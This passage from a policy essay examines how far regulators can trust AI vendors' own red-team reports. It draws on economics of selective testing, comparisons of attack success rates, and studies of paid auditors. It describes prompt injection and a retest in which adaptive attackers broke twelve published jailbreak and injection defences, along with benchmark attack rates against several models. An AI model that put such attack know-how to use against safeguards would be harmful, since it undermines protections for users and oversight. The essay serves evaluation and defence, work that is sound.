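| 6 | Tries once more, then gives up | 81% |
| 8 or more | Keeps testing until it passes | 50% |

In the last row the favourable result is worthless, because good and bad products alike eventually obtain one. Officials can respond by demanding more favourable results. A firm with a bad product needs more time and money to get them, so it may give up, while a firm with a good one carries on. If tests cost nothing, no number of favourable results is persuasive, because any firm can collect as many as it needs. Felgenhauer and Schulte also conclude that the same evidence should count for less when it comes from a firm with more at stake.

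This is a concern for AI, where a release can be worth billions and an automated attack suite may cost a few thousand dollars to run. The theoretical model assumes that each run gives an independent result, but rerunning the same suite on the same AI system doesn't provide that. Still, a vendor can cheaply vary the prompts, the judge or the version until it gets a clean run.

Selection is less harmful when officials know its extent. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of random ones. The selected results are more informative when the noise is normally distributed, though not for every distribution. For example, the best of five scores with normal noise lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, but it varies only about two thirds as much as a single random score. An official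 who knows that it is the best of five can subtract the 1.16 and get a more accurate estimate than a random score would give, but one who thinks it was the only score will probably overestimate the mean by a wide margin.

Officials can't correct a clean or not-clean verdict by subtracting from it, as the 28% in the first table shows. They would do better to ask for graded scores and the number of runs, though even then they may not make the correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment on a similar model, found that people playing the researcher behaved much as theory predicts, while those playing the evaluator deviated significantly. The researcher always gained from being able to manipulate the sample in the experiment, although in theory the researcher sometimes loses.

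### Could a register of tests backfire?

*Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) gives a reason to doubt the obvious remedy for hidden tests, which is to register every test in advance, as sponsors of medical trials must. In its model, the firm designs its own tests, and officials get better information when those tests are private than when they are public. When tests are private, the firm has to choose one informative enough to convince officials that it would not have quietly run another after a bad result.

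*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) finds conditions under which private testing benefits both the vendor and the regulator. The two agree about products that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but the vendor would take more risk in between. Suppose both think a product is 80% likely to be safe. The regulator will approve anything above 70%, and the vendor would want to sell anything above 30%. There is time for three more tests, each right 75% of the time.

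One bad result would lower the probability that the product is safe to 57%. The regulator would then refuse approval, though the vendor would still want to sell. If the regulator sees every result, the vendor therefore does slightly better by not testing, and it gets approval without any tests. If testing is private, the vendor can run all three tests and withdraw the product only when all of them are bad. That would stop 42% of the unsafe products and fewer than 2% of the safe ones.

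The argument is worth taking seriously, because a vendor that fears what its logs could reveal may well test less thoroughly. But it holds only where the regulator would approve the product without further tests and the vendor is free to skip them. A rule that sets a minimum attack budget removes that freedom. A register could reduce testing unless it comes with such a minimum, which would give officials the tests as well as the count.

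### Standards of proof when the applicant pays

Officials can also influence testing through the amount of evidence they demand. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research, publishes the results as they arrive and can give up at any time. The regulator wants a lot of evidence, partly because the applicant pays for it. But if it keeps asking for more, the applicant abandons promising products too early. Both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply.

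If research is free and delay does no harm, this commitment always leads to correct decisions. When research is expensive, Henry and Ottaviani find that society may be better off letting the applicant decide when to stop and submit. But their measure of welfare includes the applicant's profit as well as the regulator's payoff, and nobody in their model can hide a result. Both features make the applicant look better than a vendor that hides failed tests.

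Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, are more worried about bluffing. In their example, a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. If companies then tested twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless, even though the trial hasn't changed.

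They apply the same arithmetic to simplified versions of the FDA's drug rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials makes it unprofitable to test a placebo in the hope of approval if the market is worth $10 billion, but not if it is worth $100 billion. If one success out of two is enough, the expected profit from a placebo in a $10 billion market is $444 million.

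The same reasoning gives a minimum detection probability for adversarial tests. If a test catches a flawed system with probability *d*, the system passes with probability 1 − *d*. If the test costs *C* and release brings a profit of *R*, a vendor that knows about the flaw gains nothing by submitting the system when (1 − *d*)*R* ≤ *C*, or *d* ≥ 1 − *C*/*R*. For a $1 million test and a $100 million profit, the test would have to catch at least 99% of flawed systems. No red team could honestly promise that, so testing alone will not deter a vendor willing to submit a system it knows is flawed.

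Bates and colleagues solve this by making the reward grow with the evidence. They measure the strength of the evidence with e-values, scores that average no more than 1 when the product is bad. If the permitted profit is never more than the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, a company with a bad product can't expect to earn back more than it spent on the trial. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to applicants that watch the results arrive and choose when to stop. The chance that a bad product's evidence score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, no matter how the applicant decides when to stop.

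A regulator could use this for staged releases. Suppose testing costs $1 million. Reaching a score of 20 could earn a limited release worth $10 million, and reaching 100 could earn a wider one worth another $50 million. A bad product's expected reward is at most 10/20 + 50/100, or $1 million, so a developer can't expect to profit from testing one. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) studies the related problem of designing rewards so that a developer honestly states, before the experiment, how large an effect it expects.

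These schemes suit drug trials better than red teaming. Calculating an e-value requires knowing how often a bad product would produce results as good as those observed. For a clean red-team report, that is how often the testers would have missed a real flaw, which nobody knows. The schemes also deter only vendors that know their product is bad. A vendor that sincerely believes in a flawed system will pay for the test and may pass it.

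### Penalties, liability and required logs

The case for relying on vendors is that the law can make dishonesty expensive. Suppose the test in the example above catches 90% of flawed systems, so a bluffing vendor gets through one time in ten. Bluffing stops being profitable if the expected penalty for releasing a flawed system is at least $90 million. If only half of such flaws ever come to light, the penalty has to be $180 million. A large company could pay that, but a start-up would go bankrupt first, which limits how much the threat can deter.

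Penalties can also discourage concealment. Suppose a vendor finds a flaw shortly before release, and fixing it would cost $20 million in delay. If investigators have a 25% chance of later proving that the vendor knew, the penalty must exceed $80 million to make disclosure worthwhile. Mandatory logs, like those the EU requires for high-risk AI, might raise the chance of proof to 80%, which would lower that threshold to $25 million. Officials could also see from the logs how many tests took place, so they could again treat a vendor's silence as a sign of bad results.

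But a penalty for hiding known flaws also rewards vendors for not finding them. A firm that never runs a difficult attack has no result to log or conceal. Liability for the harm itself, regardless of what the vendor knew, avoids this problem as long as victims can trace the harm to the system. Where they can't, officials need to require a minimum amount of testing. With severe penalties, full logs and a required testing budget, a vendor's clean report could deserve nearly as much weight as an outsider's. If any of these is missing, the vendor can save money by searching less, hiding more or both.

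### Why a damaging finding counts for more

Even a weak test can provide strong evidence when it finds something. Suppose the weak test from the start, which catches 20% of serious flaws, also raises a false alarm on 2% of sound systems. If 30% of systems are flawed, a clean report still leaves about a 26% risk that the system is flawed, while a damaging report raises that risk to 81%. If the vendor hides half of its damaging reports at random, the ones that appear are as strong as before, and only the clean reports become weaker evidence.

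Vendors also have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, unlike bounty hunters and competitors. A bounty hunter who reports serious flaws in 20% of flawed systems and 20% of sound ones provides no information about which systems are flawed. Officials can check a damaging report by repeating the attack, which may take an afternoon, but to check a clean report they would have to repeat the whole search.

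One of Kaur's results seems to point the other way. With 520 prompts, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one when the rate in question is above about one in 750. This is correct but applies to a narrow question. If officials are trying to decide whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, they should expect about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. If they want to know whether anyone can make the system reveal a customer's account details at all, one reproduced failure answers the question, and 520 refusals do not. Most serious flaws raise the second kind of question.

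A vendor's admission of some flaws should not make an official trust the rest of its report more. Felgenhauer and Schulte discuss a 2011 model by Wioletta Dziuda in which a self-interested advocate volunteers some arguments against its own case to resemble an honest one. The decision-maker in that model recognizes the tactic and gives the concessions no weight. A vendor could likewise report three minor flaws to make its silence about a major one more convincing. An official should get the three flaws fixed and ask the same questions about the attack budget as they would if the report had listed none.

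## Experiments in which outsiders attacked what vendors had tested

One rough way to estimate a test's detection probability is to have someone else attack the same system and see what the first testers missed. Researchers, competition organisers and AI developers have published many such results, but the results are hard to compare because two success rates for the same system often measure different things.

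### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for comparing two tests. The tests must have the same goals, define success the same way and count attempts the same way. The judge, whether a person or a program, must also be accurate enough on both systems that its mistakes don't create the difference in results.

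Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for an older method. But the new method drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the older method drew only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the extra answers alone could explain the gap.

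Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more varied, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, a single try had succeeded for 31% of them, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%. The judges differed slightly, so even these figures are only roughly comparable. A vendor that tries each request once and an outsider who tries it 50 times could therefore publish very different rates even if the outsider had discovered nothing.

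The requests were also a problem. One of the supposedly harmful ones asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied.

A judge's mistakes can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both systems. If *a* is the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate is on average:

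reported rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

In another of their examples, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet attacks appear to succeed 46% of the time against the first system and 60% against the second, because the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures as successes on the first, but recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on the second. Real judges' error rates also differ between systems. Testers of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, found that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of answering for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

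Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. A regulator that expects to compare a vendor's results with an outsider's should therefore ask both for a record of every attempt. All six authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems and might welcome doubts about high attack success rates, but anyone can check their arithmetic. The authors also exempt red teaming meant only to show that a failure is possible.

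### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%, for example, and Data Sentinel had missed almost no attacks. Designers in this field usually test against a fixed list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues did adapt their attacks, with these results:

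| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
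| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues used both software and people. One attack program, a language model that learned from the target's replies, had 32 sessions of five rounds for each target. Another program, which built new attacks from its most promising earlier ones, could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much it would cost.

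The successful attacks often needed few queries. The breeding program's median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence, excluding scenarios it never broke. Most designers could have run 110 queries, but they lacked an attacker that changed tactics after each failure, and building one takes skill that a query count doesn't measure.

With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in a standard fixed set, yet the breeding program succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. A designer could therefore have added a useless defence, run the fixed set and reported a perfect score. Some defences did help GPT-5 Mini against the breeding program. Spotlighting, for instance, cut the program's success rate to 47%, but on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the rate only from 100% to 99%.

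People were still better attackers than the program. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one entrant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the entrants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had one run. Only three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios. One beat the program, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

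This experiment also produced two success rates that are misleading to compare without knowing how each was counted. In one scenario that used MELON to protect a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of the entrants' submissions succeeded. The program succeeded in 89% of scenarios against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first rate includes every failed submission, even those by beginners, while the second counts a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked.

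The retest is strong evidence that even honest designers can badly overestimate a defence when they choose the attacks themselves. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because most of the 12 were research defences, although Model Armor is a Google product, and the retesters studied each one alone, whereas vendors usually combine several with account monitoring. The learning program also received a description of how each defence worked, but the competition's entrants did not even know whether a defence was running, so inside knowledge can't explain all of the failures.

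An official can't infer from 12 failures out of 12 what share of all clean reports are wrong, partly because of how the defences were chosen. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios, though such defences limit what an agent can do. The retesters also had close ties to the industry, as nine of the 14 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

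Outsiders have also broken defences for image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues fully or partly broke seven of nine defences from a single conference. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, even though the designers had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Success after one attempt and after a hundred

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. The most useful cards show how the attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. The middle column gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column is a calculation of what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

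| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

An official who saw only the first row might wrongly think the model fairly safe, and one who extrapolated from it would wrongly expect almost certain failure after 100 attempts. The extrapolation fails probably because the model resists some attacks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Vendors therefore need to measure the rate at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

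Vendors also need to report attack success rates separately for each way of using the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. A system card that covered only that test would have reported no successful attacks. But when the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

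By contrast, some tests yield only a single figure. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, Anthropic reports that the model refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests when it ran without the extra safeguards. Each of the 61 requests was sent ten times, so the model failed to refuse about 59 times out of 610. The figure would be the same whether those failures all came from six requests that nearly always work or from 59 different requests that each worked once. In the first case, an attacker who wanted help with a particular crime would usually get nowhere, but in the second, repeating the request would nearly always work.

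The card also includes a rare test in which the attacker improved but the scenarios stayed the same. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success.

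| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, extra filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so a weak test can even rank models in the wrong order. The extra filter cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in every scenario. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers seldom know their target so well. That is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it also applies to the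 earlier attacker, which trained on the same scenarios and had much lower success rates.

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, its card reported an even lower success rate for Shade on 40 coding scenarios. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, and at least once in 13 of the scenarios. The rate probably rose to 2.68% in the later card because what Gray Swan tested had changed. In the later run, a cybersecurity filter could pass requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which served 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack on "Fable 5.1" by either version of Shade in these scenarios was actually on Opus 4.8. Customers would get the same substitution, so testing this way is reasonable, but an official comparing two cards would need to know about it.

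Labels can also change between cards. In July Anthropic called its browser test "adaptive" and reported that no attack in 129 environments succeeded against Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on. In the later card, Anthropic reports the same result for Opus 5 in a similar test with 110 environments, but doesn't call the test adaptive. According to that card, testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, a clean record against attacks made for another model deserves much less weight than one against attackers who could adapt.

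### When the public attacks the same models

Opus 4.5 was also one of 13 models attacked in a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan ran the event, and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with several AI developers. The entrants broke every model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but still worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, at 8.5%, and worked in all 37.

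The outsiders' rate for Opus 4.5 is therefore about a ninth of the 4.7% in the benchmark. It is lower because the two tests selected and scored attacks differently, not because the public was gentler. The benchmark used strong attacks, while the competition counted every exploratory try and required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user as well as carry it out. Opus 4.5 hid the action in about 24% of the attacks that triggered it. Counting every harmful action would have raised its rate roughly fourfold, to about 2%.

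In the competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts and never levelled off, so a fourth week would probably have produced more. Dziemian and colleagues also found one template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single entrant submitted all 63 successful attacks of that kind, and even a large, skilled and diligent in-house team might not include that person.

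They also replayed a selection of successful attacks on other models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor with a strong model can therefore get a clean report by replaying attacks that beat weaker ones. A successful attack did not always work again, even on the model it had beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, it worked again at least half the time, so an official who fails once to reproduce an outsider's finding should try several more times before dismissing it.

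Gray Swan turns attacks from these competitions into a benchmark. Targeted models usually do worse, so Anthropic makes comparisons fairer by reporting results only for models that the entrants did not target. Fable 5.1's very low rate on the benchmark, 1.0% after 15 attempts, therefore comes from attacks that people developed against other models.

Gray Swan also attacks models on behalf of developers, so it is not a pure outsider. The paper's co-authors include employees of the British institute, its American counterpart and several developers whose models were attacked. But the entrants chose their own attacks, saw the models only under false names and could win money by breaking them. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and the two government institutes received all the attacks. A regulator could copy that arrangement to prevent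 a vendor from deciding which failures officials see.

Neither the benchmark nor the competition tested a complete commercial product with all its defences. Bug bounties can come closer. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bounty on what was then its newest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when that model's card came out. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bounty on prompt injection against commercial agents, with its own model Beam among the targets.

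### When outsiders find little

In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, only Anthropic's attack budget was public, so nobody can tell whether Amazon's researchers succeeded through greater effort or greater skill. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique they found "in over 99% of cases". That rate is hard to interpret without a rule for what counts as a case. If each attempt is a case, the filter offers little protection against someone who keeps trying.

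With Fable 5.1, insiders and hired outsiders both attacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and neither group found a serious new weakness:

| Tester | Attack budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own attack program | Up to 400 calls to the model per task, eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
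| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's Shade | 24 tasks on vulnerable code, 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |

Agreement among four testers is better evidence than any one tester's result, especially because they used different methods, but it is still modest evidence. Seventy-four hours is about two weeks' work for one person, and less than a tenth of the 1,000 hours that bounty hunters spent on Fable 5. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs and published their results in its own card, so their work was not fully independent.

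Trajectory Labs' result also depended on Anthropic's judgement. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that all 11 involved only help that its policy allows. In four of them, the testers produced a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's answers with a less capable model's work. Anthropic doesn't count these four as breaks because the less capable model supplied the critical steps, and it expects that weaker models could do as well on their own.

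Someone could easily test that expectation by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same number of hours without Fable 5.1. If it produced the same four exploits, Anthropic's reading would be right. If it produced none, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something that its safeguards should have withheld. A regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting the clean result, and have someone other than Anthropic judge the outcome.

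## Experiments on who chooses and pays the tester

Anthropic chose and paid two of the outside teams that attacked Claude Fable 5.1, and we cannot tell from their results whether the money influenced what they found. Researchers in other fields have been better able to study this question because they could compare a paid tester's report with the truth. The most convincing study is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomised trial with factories in Gujarat, India.

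### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file an environmental audit every year. At the time of the trial, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in wastewater and smoke, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

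The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. The regulator also punished polluters, cutting off utilities at least once at about one in ten of the factories in the year before the trial.

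Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. An AI regulator could make the same check by asking what a vendor paid for a test and whether that sum could have covered the attack budget in the report.

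The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
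- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the usual rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check both groups.

| Measure | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
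| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with re-checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that only 41% did. So at least 52 of every 93 clean reports were wrong. An official who knew that 59% of plants broke the limit should have lowered the estimated chance that a particular plant did so only to about 56% after reading a clean report on it.

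The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Reported pollution levels still differed when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the trial. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

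Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination of four changes would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few to measure the effects precisely. The changes also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even with re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. There is some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped further in the second year. Even so, a regulator that copied only the central pool could not rely on getting close to an 80% improvement.

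Re-checking is also harder for AI, because confirming a clean red-team report takes far more work than measuring the same chimney again. Duflo and colleagues mention an alternative from economic theory, which David Rahman proposed in 2012, of secretly changing the thing under inspection to see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a vendor plant known weaknesses in the version that testers receive. A team that found 12 of 20 would have a roughly 60% chance of detecting flaws of that kind. Even a rough estimate would help, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the vendor would have to keep them secret.

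### Bond ratings and car inspections

Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change.

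When issuers paid Moody's but investors still paid S&P, S&P's ratings were lower. After issuers began paying S&P too, in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from being generous. Any other cause would have to have affected S&P in 1974 but not Moody's. The comparison shows that who paid affected the ratings, though it does not prove that the earlier, lower ratings were more accurate.

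Duflo and colleagues summarise more recent studies with similar results. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, within a single agency, surveillance staff judged bundled debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. Their study suggests that a vendor's own staff can produce better judgements if they are separate enough from sales.

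Car owners in many places choose who inspects their vehicle's emissions, and most want it to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. In 2002, Thomas Hubbard had found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to an inspector that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

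Neither study assigned competitors or results at random, so some of the difference may reflect the cars or their owners. Still, the finding about competition is a warning for AI policy. Governments want more firms to enter AI evaluation because qualified testers are scarce, but if vendors choose among those firms, having more of them also makes it easier to find a lenient one.

### Bias without fraud

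The Gujarat auditors who made up readings knew what they were doing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman describe a less deliberate process they call moral seduction. An auditor who wants to keep a client gives it the benefit of the doubt on one ambiguous question, then on a slightly larger one, and sincerely believes each decision was fair. Threats of prosecution do little to correct a bias the auditor hasn't noticed.

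In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounts in several ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for someone else. The imaginary clients could not pay them, so taking the client's side in their heads was enough to make approval more likely.

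Red teaming involves many judgements like this. Suppose a bank's chat assistant reveals the last four digits of another customer's account number. One tester might call this a serious leak, while another might call it harmless because the digits are useless on their own. A tester who hopes for more work from the bank may lean towards calling it harmless without intending to mislead. The regulator can limit this bias by having the parties define a serious flaw before testing starts, and by having someone with no stake in the contract classify borderline cases.

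### When reputation and liability hold testers back

Not every study finds that paid testers favour the client. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees accountants earned from a struggling company and their willingness to warn that it might fail. They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from pleasing a client. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) studied rating changes at Moody's and S&P and likewise concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations than about pleasing issuers.

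Those results predate the 2008 failure of the mortgage ratings, but they are compatible with the studies that found bias. Concern for reputation limits bias most when mistakes become public and the tester has many clients. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, everyone can see that its auditors gave no warning. A jailbreak that a red team missed may never become public, or may do so after the vendor has replaced the model. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so losing one as a client could also cost a specialist evaluator a large share of its income.

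Liability can also make evaluators' reports less useful. Congress exposed rating agencies to more legal risk in 2010. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that the agencies then gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. AI evaluators who feared lawsuits might similarly report every odd answer as a serious flaw, which would protect them but wouldn't help officials decide which systems to worry about. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would instead protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Careless evaluators would then face little legal risk.

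### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

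The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to hold the first board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

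This order is awkward because an auditor could start work a month before the company settles the standards its controls must meet. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later judge its own work. The company also selects and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. In one respect the accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system, because the factories' auditors had to send their reports to the regulator, while an AI company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board.

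Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, complains that the accord does not define who may do these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain from the minimum qualifications and accreditation that the article recommends. The criticism is still right. Those requirements would improve the accord, as would the article's other proposals, disclosing conflicts and independently reviewing audit quality. But Gujarat already had qualified, certified auditors, and they produced bad reports because their customers could choose them.

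### What the states have passed

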